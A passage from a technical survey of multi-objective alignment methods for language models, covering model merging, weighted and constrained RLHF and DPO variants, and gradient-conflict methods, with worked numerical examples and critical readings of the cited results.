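One remedy, proposed in *Bone Soups* (Xie et al., 2025), is to train each expert on a skewed mix of the rewards instead of a single one, then merge the experts. In the toy model, an expert trained with weights of 0.8 on R₁ and 0.2 on R₂ ends up at (0.5, 0.06), and one with the weights reversed ends up at (0.94, 0.5). An even merge of the two scores −0.83 on both rewards, close to the −0.8 of direct training. Mixing the rewards can help because the straight line between these experts is shorter than the line between single-reward experts and stays nearer to the curve of best compromises. But the best score on R₁ along this line is only −0.26, so a user who cares only about R₁ would still want the expert trained on R₁ alone.

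### Editing the changes before adding them

Other refinements keep the specialized experts and try to remove the parts of their training that interfere. They work with *task vectors*. An expert's task vector is the difference between its parameters and those of the starting model θ₀, and the merged model is

θ₀ + Σ w_i (θ_i − θ₀)

If the coefficients sum to one, this is the same as averaging the experts. Writing it this way lets a developer edit or rescale each change before adding it.

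Suppose training raised one parameter by 0.03 in the helpfulness expert and lowered it by 0.01 in the harmlessness expert. Averaging the two changes gives a rise of 0.01, so the merged model keeps only a third of the helpfulness expert's change. This may be a fair compromise, but if the small decrease was an accident of training that does nothing for harmlessness, merging has weakened the helpfulness expert's contribution for no benefit.

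Sparsified merging deals with this by setting many of the changes to zero:

- TIES keeps the largest changes in each task vector. For every parameter, it then chooses the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes that go that way. In the example, it would keep the full rise of 0.03.
- DARE deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which leaves the expected change the same. If it deletes 90% from each of two experts, both changes survive for only about 1% of parameters, so collisions become rare.
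- DELLA also deletes at random but is more likely to delete small changes than large ones.

TIES targets parameter changes with opposing signs, while DARE relies on many of the changes in fine-tuned models being redundant. Neither method can identify which large changes matter for behaviour. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the ranking of sparsified methods varied with the model. Adding the TIES rule to DELLA worked better than adding it to DARE on Llama-3, but worse on Mistral.

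Deleting individual numbers can also do damage, because the parameters of a layer form a matrix and work together. Task singular vector merging, or TSVM, edits whole patterns instead. It starts with a standard operation from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, which writes an expert's change to a layer as a sum:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern, v_j, in the layer's input and adds another, u_j, to the layer's output. The singular value s_j scales the added pattern. TSVM keeps only the k strongest terms from each expert.

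Two experts can still interfere if they react to similar inputs. For example, the helpfulness expert might respond to medical questions by adding detail and the harmlessness expert by adding caution, though real patterns are rarely so easy to name. If both detect nearly the same v, adding their changes triggers both responses at once. TSVM replaces the experts' vectors with the closest set in which all are perpendicular to one another, so an input that exactly matches one expert's pattern no longer triggers the other's response. This also alters what each expert learned, and it alters more when the experts overlap more.

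### How RESM weights experts and layers

Yang and colleagues added two steps to TSVM and called the result RESM. They were concerned about noise in preference data because it leaves meaningless changes in every expert, and these changes accumulate as more models are merged. They also objected to keeping the same number k of terms in every layer, since training changes some layers much more evenly than others.

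The first step gives each expert a weight in each layer. For every row of the layer's change matrix, the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the absolute changes. It keeps only the outliers, meaning the changes larger than μ + 3σ, and adds up their sizes over the whole layer. An expert's weight is its total divided by the total for all experts:

α_i = outliers_i / Σ_j outliers_j

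If the outliers in one layer add up to 6 for the helpfulness expert and 2 for the harmlessness expert, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The program multiplies each expert's singular values by that expert's weight before merging.

This step assumes that a few large changes show the real direction of training and that the many small ones are mostly noise. Within a layer, the expert with the larger outliers gets the larger weight, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' claim that dividing by the total prevents experts with large updates from dominating. If a harmlessness expert learned to refuse through many small changes, it could lose influence even though those changes were useful.

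The second step sets the number of terms to keep. Let Ω be the share of parameters in a layer that moved by less than 0.1, averaged over the experts, and let d be the layer's width. RESM keeps

k = d · (0.2 + 0.6Ω)

terms, rounded down. In a layer of width 4,096, it keeps 819 terms if every parameter moved by at least 0.1, 2,048 if half of them did, and 3,276 if none did. Yang and colleagues reason that when only a few parameters change, the weaker terms may hold important information, while a layer that changed everywhere can afford more compression.

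The cutoff of 0.1 is surprisingly high, because fine-tuning usually changes individual parameters by far less. If the program applies the cutoff to the raw changes, Ω will be close to 1 nearly everywhere, so k will hardly vary between layers. Removing either step lowered RESM's overall gain on Llama-3 by a little more than one percentage point, but for the second step this may only mean that keeping more terms helps, whether or not their number adapts to the layer.

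### Training experts that are easier to merge

*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVA, a method designed to prevent interference during training rather than repair it afterwards, as the methods above do. MVA trains the experts one after another with DPO. For each expert after the first, it penalizes statistical dependence between that expert's task vector and those of the earlier experts. It measures dependence with HSIC, which detects nonlinear relationships as well as simple correlation.

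MVA also drops the rule that the coefficients must sum to one. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so a developer can add two task vectors at full strength instead of half strength. If the vectors are perpendicular and both have length 1, the even average moves the model by 0.71 and the full sum moves it by 1.41. Xu and colleagues call this extrapolation, although it never scales an expert's change beyond its original size. They generate many combinations, score them on validation prompts and keep the ones that no other combination dominates.

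They tested the two ideas separately with Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two small reward models supplied the scores, and higher is better:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free coefficients only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Decorrelated experts only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

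Most of the improvement came from decorrelation. Xu and colleagues found that each decorrelated expert alone performed about as well as an ordinary DPO expert, so the penalty seems to help mainly when the experts are merged. In the same study, rewarded soups improved only moderately on single-objective training. This weakness was clearest on Anthropic's data, where the two objectives conflict more than in the study's other dataset, which fits the earlier finding that soups do worse when rewards oppose each other.

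There are two reasons for caution. First, MVA penalizes statistical dependence between experts, which can arise without conflict. Two experts may make similar changes because both objectives benefit from them, as one would expect for helpfulness and correctness, and the penalty discourages these changes along with harmful ones. Second, free coefficients let the merged model move further from the base model than averaging does. All the methods used β = 0.1, but that limits how far each expert moves during its own training, not how far the merged model moves. Some of the gain may therefore come from a larger KL budget.

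MVA is also somewhat less convenient than a rewarded soup. Separate teams can train the experts in a rewarded soup without coordinating, whereas each new MVA expert has to be trained against the task vectors of all the earlier ones.

### Filling the gaps between trained models

A more modest use of merging is to fill in trade-offs between models already trained on mixed objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this in a second study, alongside their work on predicting conflict. They used MODPO to train versions of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness. They then tried to produce models for the weights in between with little compute, and compared the results with models trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

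One option was to merge the two neighbours of the target weight in equal parts. The other was to use the nearest trained model as it was, choosing either from the six models above or from a coarser set with weights of only 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm, with lower costs being better. Averaged over both scores, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by 1.14. The nearest model differed by 1.69 with the fine set and 2.40 with the coarse one. (These averages leave out the target of 0.5, which the coarse set already contained.)

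Merging was not closer everywhere. The table compares it with the nearest model from the fine set:

| Target weight | Helpfulness gap, merged | Helpfulness gap, nearest | Cost gap, merged | Cost gap, nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.82 | 4.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 2.12 |
| 0.7 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

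At 0.5, the merged model had almost the same helpfulness and cost scores as the directly trained model. At 0.9, its helpfulness score was far from the directly trained model's, and at 0.1 the gap in cost was even larger. Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so merging could not match a directly trained model whose scores fell outside that range.

However, the gaps are absolute differences, so a merged model can have a large gap because it is better. At 0.9, the merged model was much more helpful than the directly trained one (6.81 against 4.75) and slightly more harmful (a cost of 12.42 against 11.97). At 0.3, it was both more helpful (1.41 against 1.24) and less harmful (a cost of 4.37 against 5.54).

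The directly trained models were an unreliable standard. The model trained at 0.9 was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.8. The models trained at 0.6 and 0.2 were also better on both measures than those trained at 0.7 and 0.1, respectively. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with only one random seed, so these reversals may be chance variation between runs. Rame and colleagues suspected that averaging reduces such variation, which would explain why their soups sometimes beat weighted-sum training. Several direct runs at each target weight would show how much of the gap is due to merging and how much to chance.

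## Weighting and constraining rewards during training

Merging tries to approximate the model that training on the combined rewards would have produced. The more direct approach is to do that training. In weighted-sum RLHF, the developer trains a reward model for each objective, chooses a weight vector w, and runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the scores:

E[Σ w_i r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

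This lets a developer reuse existing RLHF software, but a separate run for each weight vector takes a lot of compute. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that training one model this way took 13.8 GPU hours on a safety task and 34.0 on a question-answering task. Training models for six weight vectors on the safety task would therefore take about 83 GPU hours.

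The weights also mean little unless the rewards have similar scales. If replies to a typical prompt differ by 5 points on helpfulness but only 0.5 on harmlessness, equal weights give helpfulness ten times as much influence on the sum. Such differences in scale can easily arise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement among judges produces small score gaps, so a reward model for an objective that judges often disagree about tends to have a narrow range.

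In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained models to call software tools using two rewards, a continuous score for calling the right tools and a yes-or-no check of the format. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes several replies to each prompt. GRPO adds up each reply's rewards and reinforces the replies with above-average totals. The larger tool-calling reward outweighed the format reward, and formatting did not start to improve until about step 25.

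### Frontiers that bend inward

In the first section, no weighted sum could select model B once it scored 5 on both objectives, because A (8 and 3) or C (3 and 8) always had a higher weighted score. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and training pushes that line outward until it touches the last attainable point. The line can touch the frontier where it bulges outward, but not where it dents inward.

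Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that this matters especially for language models, because the rewards depend on the parameters in a highly nonlinear way. They do, but that doesn't imply that the attainable frontier has dents. A developer could flip a coin for each prompt and send it to A or C, which would average 5.5 on both rewards and beat B. Since a policy is a probability distribution over responses, a single policy could in principle do the same, and the KL divergence of a mixture of two policies is never above the larger of their two divergences. The frontier of average rewards therefore can't bend inward if policies are unrestricted and the KL budget is fixed.

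A measured frontier still can, because a real network can't represent every distribution and training doesn't always find the best parameters. The average also doesn't show how much individual answers vary. The coin-flipping system gives a risky answer half the time and an unhelpful one the other half, so someone who wants every answer to be moderately good on both objectives might prefer B.

### MODPO: the second objective as a margin

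MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution as weighted-sum RLHF without reinforcement learning. Let r₁ be the reward for helpfulness, r₂ the reward for harmlessness, and w the weight on helpfulness. The exact solution of the RLHF objective links the combined reward to the ideal policy:

w · r₁(x, y) + (1 − w) · r₂(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

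Solving for r₁ gives

r₁(x, y) = (1/w) · (β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − (1 − w) · r₂(x, y)) + a term that depends only on x

Now take a preference pair labelled for helpfulness, with winner y_w and loser y_l. (The subscript in y_w stands for "winner" and has nothing to do with the weight.) Bradley-Terry needs only the gap in r₁ between the two responses, so the last term cancels, as it does in DPO. The gap is

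z = (1/w) · (βd − (1 − w)m)

where

d = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

m = r₂(x, y_w) − r₂(x, y_l)

Here d measures how far the policy has shifted toward the more helpful response. The margin m is that response's advantage on harmlessness, which is negative if it is the more harmful of the two. Training minimizes −log σ(z). When w is 1, the margin drops out and the loss is ordinary DPO.

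When a user requests the lethal dose of a painkiller, the response giving the exact figure is preferred for helpfulness. Suppose the harmlessness reward model scores it 2 points below the response giving a helpline number, so m = −2. Before training, d = 0. The push in the table is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to βd.

| | w = 0.8 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| z before training | 0.5 | 8 |
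| Push toward the exact figure | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| βd at the optimum, if the true gap in r₁ is 1 | 0.4 | −1.4 |

At w = 0.2, the pair has almost no effect, but it never pushes the policy toward the helpline number, since the loss always falls as d rises. That push has to come from pairs in which the safer response also won on helpfulness. A true gap of 1 means that about 27% of judges would find the helpline number more helpful. Their labels reverse the pair, so m becomes +2, and at w = 0.2 each reversed pair pushes toward the helpline number with a strength of 5. With both kinds of label in the data, training settles at the values in the last row. If β is 0.1, the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the figure by about 55 at w = 0.8 and divides them by about 1.2 million at w = 0.2. A real dataset often has only one label per pair, so the model has to learn the balance between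 labels from similar prompts.

MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, less than a third of the time weighted-sum RLHF took. In the most controlled test, Zhou and colleagues used two existing reward models instead of human judges to label the data and score the results. MODPO's frontier was at least as good as weighted-sum RLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads a model to refuse, which is safe. MODPO also beat merged DPO experts and DPO on pooled data. The question-answering results favour MODPO too, but the same learned reward models guided the training and scored the results on that task. Neither task used human evaluators.

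MODPO still needs a run for every weight, and it inherits the problem of scale, because doubling the harmlessness scores doubles m.

### Limits instead of weights

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, object that users can't easily say what a preference like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. A limit can be easier to state. The developer maximizes helpfulness under the usual KL penalty, subject to the condition that expected harm stays below a limit L. The standard way to solve this adds a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm:

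E[helpfulness] − λ · (E[harm] − L) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

After each batch, the program changes λ by η · (measured harm − L) but never lets it fall below zero. Suppose the limit L is 0.5 and the step size η is 0.5. If average harm is 0.9, λ rises by 0.2 and the next updates penalize harm more. If harm later drops to 0.3, λ falls by 0.1. Ideally, λ settles at a value that keeps harm at the limit, or λ falls to zero if the most helpful policy already meets the limit.

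Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) is an early use of this idea for language models. It requires an explicit limit on harm and a separate cost model to score it.

Once λ has settled, weighted-sum RLHF could also have found the same policy. Dividing the formula by 1 + λ gives a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on avoiding harm, with a KL strength of β/(1 + λ). If λ settles at 1.5, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. By setting a limit, the developer therefore avoids having to search for weights. λ also adjusts for differences in scale, since it keeps rising until the limit holds.

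In practice λ may not settle. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation on reinforcement learning under constraints, notes that methods of this type often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate. A limit on average harm also permits rare but severe harm. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, a model that scores 10 on one reply in 20 and 0 on the rest averages 0.5 and would meet the limit in the example.

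### MOPO: limits from preference pairs

MOPO, the method that Agnihotri and colleagues introduced, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model for training. It places the limits on win rates. For instance, the policy's replies might have to beat replies from the dataset on harmlessness at least 60% of the time. This also avoids the lack of a natural zero in Bradley-Terry scores, which makes a limit such as "harm below 0.5" hard to interpret. Training repeats these steps:

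1. Every response in the data gets a value p + λq, where p is its chance of winning on the primary objective and q its chance on the secondary one. The ideal policy raises a response's probability exponentially with this value.
2. The program estimates the policy's win rate on the secondary objective and raises λ if it is too low. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It gives extra weight to the examples that look worst for the policy, so that a lucky sample doesn't hide a broken limit.
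3. The policy learns by imitating responses from the dataset, with more weight on those that the ideal policy favours.
4. At regular intervals, the program replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and resets the limit to a fixed fraction of the win rate that this copy achieved.

With the last step, the developer doesn't have to guess a feasible limit, but the protection is weaker. If the fraction is 0.9 and the recent win rate is 70%, the new limit is 63%. If the policy then drops to 63%, the next limit is about 57%. Agnihotri and colleagues found that rewards stayed stable across different fractions and intervals, so this downward drift may be rare. Replacing the reference model also lets the policy move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would, so some of MOPO's gains may come from the larger KL divergence this permits.

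The most demanding test used three objectives and Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model. The scores are normalized rewards:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM is a single model that takes the desired weights as input. MOPO beat it on helpfulness and humour but not on harmlessness. In tests with two objectives, MOPO usually came first, though with Mistral-7B, PARM was slightly more helpful (0.48 against 0.45) and equally harmless. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that MOPO's models dominate the baselines.

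Agnihotri and colleagues also used MOPO to keep the mean length of replies within a given range. The mean fell within the range every time, though a limit on the mean does not guarantee that each reply falls within it.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Weights and limits usually apply to rewards averaged over everyone, so a large group's preferences can outweigh a small group's. Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, maximizes the reward of whichever group fares worst.

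Suppose 80% of users are pharmacists and 20% are parents, and they rate three ways of answering the question about the painkiller:

| Policy | Pharmacists | Parents | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Careful explanation | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Helpline number only | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 3 |

The average favours the exact figure, while max-min training favours the careful explanation, which seems a fair compromise. Max-min can also give a minority a veto. If the parents rated the explanation 2 instead of 5, max-min would choose the helpline number, the option that four-fifths of users like least.

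The rule also requires comparing one group's scores with another's, which is arbitrary when the scores have no natural zero. For example, adding 10 to all the parents' scores would make the pharmacists the worst-served group under every policy, and the max-min rule would then favor the exact figure. A developer could instead compare each group's improvement over the reference model, but that assumes the reference model is a fair starting point, which it may not be.

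### Protecting the weakest reward

Similar ideas work for objectives. GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO by Liu and colleagues, first deals with scale. For each reward j, it compares a reply with the other replies to the same prompt:

Z_j = (R_j − μ_j)/σ_j

Here μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of reward j within the group. GDPO then averages the Z-scores, so a pass-or-fail check counts as much as a reward that runs into the hundreds. In the tool-calling experiment, the format improved earlier than with GRPO but levelled off before reaching full compliance, perhaps because a high correctness score could still offset a bad format.

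RVPO, Montero and colleagues' method, replaces the average with a "soft minimum" over the M rewards:

A = −(1/k) · ln[(1/M) · Σ exp(−k · Z_j)]

A reply with Z-scores of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 has the same average as a reply with 0.5 on all three, so GDPO treats them as equally good. With k = 0.5, RVPO still gives the even reply 0.5 but gives the uneven one −0.04. With k = 2, the uneven reply gets −0.95, and as k grows its score approaches −1.5, its lowest Z-score. For small k, the formula is approximately the average minus k/2 times the variance across the rewards. Because RVPO penalizes unevenness within each reply, it would not reward the coin-flipping system from earlier the way a weighted sum does.

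Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or not met. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics, after every 50 of the 300 training steps. These are the average scores of the 14B models over five training seeds:

| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
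| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GRPO, one overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Strict minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The gap between 0.254 and 0.207 overstates RVPO's advantage, because GDPO's best score was the lowest of any method tested at this size. Asking the judge for one overall score came within 0.012 of RVPO, less than the variation between RVPO's seeds. The best-checkpoint scores are also somewhat inflated for every method, since the team picked those checkpoints by their HealthBench scores. RVPO's clearer advantage at this size is that its score fell less by the end of training. With 7B models, two other methods finished slightly ahead of it.

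RVPO doesn't distinguish between a reward that is low because the model is weak and one that is low because the judge is unreliable. When half of one criterion's marks were flipped at random, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the influence, compared with 2.10 times under the strict minimum.

Normalizing the rewards can also cancel the priorities a developer sets. The medical criteria came with importance weights, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional. Multiplying a reward by 0.3 before normalization has no effect, since μ_j and σ_j shrink by the same factor, so standard GDPO and RVPO treated optional criteria like essential ones. With a 7B model, applying the weights after normalization raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 that RVPO scored without this change. This was a single run, so it is only weak evidence that applying the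 declared weights helps about as much as protecting the weakest criterion.

### Weights that change during training

Some objectives are easier to learn than others. A model can learn to write shorter answers within a few updates, while its accuracy improves slowly. Fixed weights may therefore waste effort on an objective that has stopped improving. Lu and colleagues tested two remedies.

The first method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the total reward by 0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV), where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the frontier of the earlier ones. The factor is 0.5 if the checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. The factor doesn't change the balance between objectives. It should have no effect in standard GRPO, because it is the same for every reply and GRPO divides it out when it normalizes the totals. The results with GRPO were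 mixed.

The second remedy does change the balance. With g_i as the gradient of objective i, it computes

I_i = ⟨g_i, Σ_k g_k⟩

and multiplies each weight by exp(ηI_i/μ), where η is the step size and μ a constant that damps the changes. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. Take g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), which conflict. The sum is (1, 1), so I₁ = 2 and I₂ = 0. With η/μ = 0.5, equal weights become 0.73 and 0.27 after one update. (The gradients themselves stay as they are, unlike in methods that edit them to remove the conflict.)

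Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, with no preferences from the developer. With GRPO, the second remedy matched the accuracy of the best fixed-weight run (0.836) and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. Its answers also scored higher on clarity, at 0.980 against 0.948. It lowered the weight on brevity from a third to about 0.2 and shifted most of the difference to accuracy.

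These objectives were largely compatible. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report only limited gains. The rule could also be risky for harmlessness. If several other objectives reward fuller answers, the rule can reduce the weight on harmlessness because it conflicts with them.

### Choosing the rule

Even when a method sets its own weights, someone has to decide which objectives should take priority. For models A, B and C from the first section, that decision changes which model is selected. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness selects A. Maximizing helpfulness with harmlessness of at least 5 selects B, and raising the minimum to 7 selects C. Maximizing the lower of the two scores also selects B. The models' scores are the same in every case, and measuring the models further would not show which rule is right.

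That is a value judgement about how much risk to accept for a given amount of help, and the people affected may disagree. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that training on one averaged preference "picks winners among objectives that people would weight differently". They leave the choice of weight to each stakeholder, so a hospital and a school could deploy different models from the same family. Each would still have to decide whose preferences its weight should reflect, since a hospital's users, for example, include both pharmacists and worried parents.

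## Resolving conflicts between gradients

Each training step has to combine the objectives' gradients, the directions in which their scores rise fastest, into one change to the parameters. In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, the gradient for helpfulness might be g₁ = (2, 0) and the gradient for harmlessness g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). A small step changes each score in proportion to the inner product of the step's direction and that objective's gradient.

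The inner product of g₁ and g₂ is 2 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −1.2. It is negative, so the gradients conflict, meaning that a step along either one lowers the other's score. Their sum, (1.4, 0.8), raises helpfulness at a rate of 2.8 but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 0.2. Harmlessness falls because the gradients have equal weight in the sum and g₁ is twice as long as g₂. A step in the direction (0.17, 0.56) would avoid this loss and raise both scores.

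Gradients can conflict even when the labels are consistent. Training a model to explain tax forms more fully might also strengthen a general tendency to comply, making the model more likely to help plan a robbery even though no preference pair rewards that. This side effect would come from using the same parameters for both kinds of request. Gradient methods have the best chance of helping with conflicts like this.

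### The shortest combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, takes the shortest of all the weighted averages of the gradients. That is, it chooses non-negative coefficients c_i that sum to one and minimize

‖Σ c_i g_i‖²

For two gradients, the coefficient on g₁ is (‖g₂‖² − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩)/‖g₁ − g₂‖², limited to the range 0 to 1. In the example it is 2.2/7.4, or about 0.297, and the resulting direction is (0.17, 0.56). The weighted averages of g₁ and g₂ lie on the line segment between them, and the shortest average is perpendicular to it. This average therefore has the same inner product with both gradients, so both scores rise at a rate of 0.35.

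If the shortest average is zero, the gradients cancel and MGDA stops. The model is then at a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small step improves every objective. Every smooth point on the frontier meets this condition. In the toy model from the section on merging, the best equal-weight compromise was at (0.8, 0.2), where the gradients of the two rewards are exactly opposed, at (−1.6, −1.6) and (1.6, 1.6). A method can avoid needless conflict on the way to the frontier, but once training arrives there, improving one objective makes another worse.

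A Pareto-stationary point isn't necessarily Pareto-optimal, and may be far from the frontier. Suppose a model refuses every medical question. A small step toward answering makes it give both safe and dangerous details, so helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls. A small step the other way lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness. MGDA would stop there, even though a model that had learned to tell dangerous details from safe ones would score higher on both objectives.

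Some papers on language models confuse Pareto stationarity with Pareto optimality. He and Maghsudi prove that their method converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but they describe it as a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse, which is the definition of Pareto optimality.

MGDA's result also depends on where it starts. In the toy model, the expert for R₁ is at (0, 0), where R₁ is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. If MGDA started there, it would never move, and R₂ would stay at −5. That point is on the frontier, but only a user who cares only about R₁ would choose it, and MGDA has no weights that users can set to reach a different one.

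### Changing how the gradients combine

PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, g₁ becomes

g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩/‖g₂‖²) · g₂ = (1.28, 0.96)

and g₂ becomes (0, 0.8) by the same rule. Their sum is (1.28, 1.76), which improves both objectives.

CAGrad, from 2021, starts from the average gradient g₀ and adds a correction no longer than c · ‖g₀‖, where c is between 0 and 1. Within that limit, it chooses the update that most improves the objective that gains least. With c = 0.4, the update in the example is (0.51, 0.66). Because the correction is limited, CAGrad can't always improve both objectives. If the average gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, harmlessness still falls with c = 0.4, though at a rate of 0.16 instead of the 0.76 it would be without the correction.

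In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that MGDA improves all objectives at the same rate, even if one is already nearly optimal. They also point out that the shortest gradient has the most influence on MGDA's direction. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest average. With p = 1, all gradients have length 1, and the direction in the example is (0.2, 0.4). With p = 2, the direction in the example matches PCGrad's.

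The methods produce steps of different lengths, so the table shows how fast each score would rise for a step of the same length in each direction:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.74 | −0.12 |
| MGDA | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PCGrad | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| CAGrad, equal weights, c = 0.4 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

A large gradient may only mean that the reward has a larger scale, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign that an objective still needs work. Doubling every helpfulness score would change g₁ to (4, 0) and turn MGDA's direction further toward harmlessness. GAPO's direction with p = 1 would stay the same, which seems a better reason to use GAPO than the one Li and colleagues give.

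To test GAPO, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Higher scores are better:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

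The model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. GAPO with p = 1 beat MGDA mainly on harmlessness, and it beat MGDA on both scores when Li and colleagues tested the same models on Anthropic's prompts. This comparison has no model trained on a fixed weighted sum, so it shows what rescaling adds to MGDA but not what MGDA adds to fixed weights. (Studies of multi-task learning have found that well-tuned fixed weights can match such optimizers.)

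Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so the team used gradients from the model's last layer instead. A direction that improves both objectives in the last layer may not do so in the others, which weakens the guarantee.

A version called P-GAPO lets a user set the weights. It rescales the gradients to length 1 and adds them with those weights instead of finding the shortest average, so it loses MGDA's guarantee. In the example, harmlessness falls whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.625.

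### RACO: limiting the correction

Most of these methods began outside language modelling. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) adapts MGDA to DPO, and Chen, Li and colleagues adapt CAGrad to DPO in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026). Their method, RACO, uses no reward model. Each objective has its own labels for the preference pairs and its own DPO loss, and the user chooses a weight w_i for each loss.

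Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad could correct too much. Its correction is a mix of the gradients, with coefficients p_i, and most of the mix may come from an objective the user hardly cares about. RACO caps each p_i at the user's weight w_i, then rescales the new mix to the correction's original length, so only the direction can change. This clipping has no effect if the correction consists entirely of the low-priority objective's gradient.

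A small example in the paper has two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| Method and steps | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
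| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only CAGrad improves both objectives on the first step. RACO worsens objective 1 even more than the plain weighted sum does, because the user gave that objective a weight of only 0.05. This respects the user's priorities but doesn't prevent harm to the lower-weighted objective. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss.

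Chen and colleagues also prove that any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so training on the fixed weights could in principle stop there too. Any advantage of RACO must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point than plain training would, or from making more progress in a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

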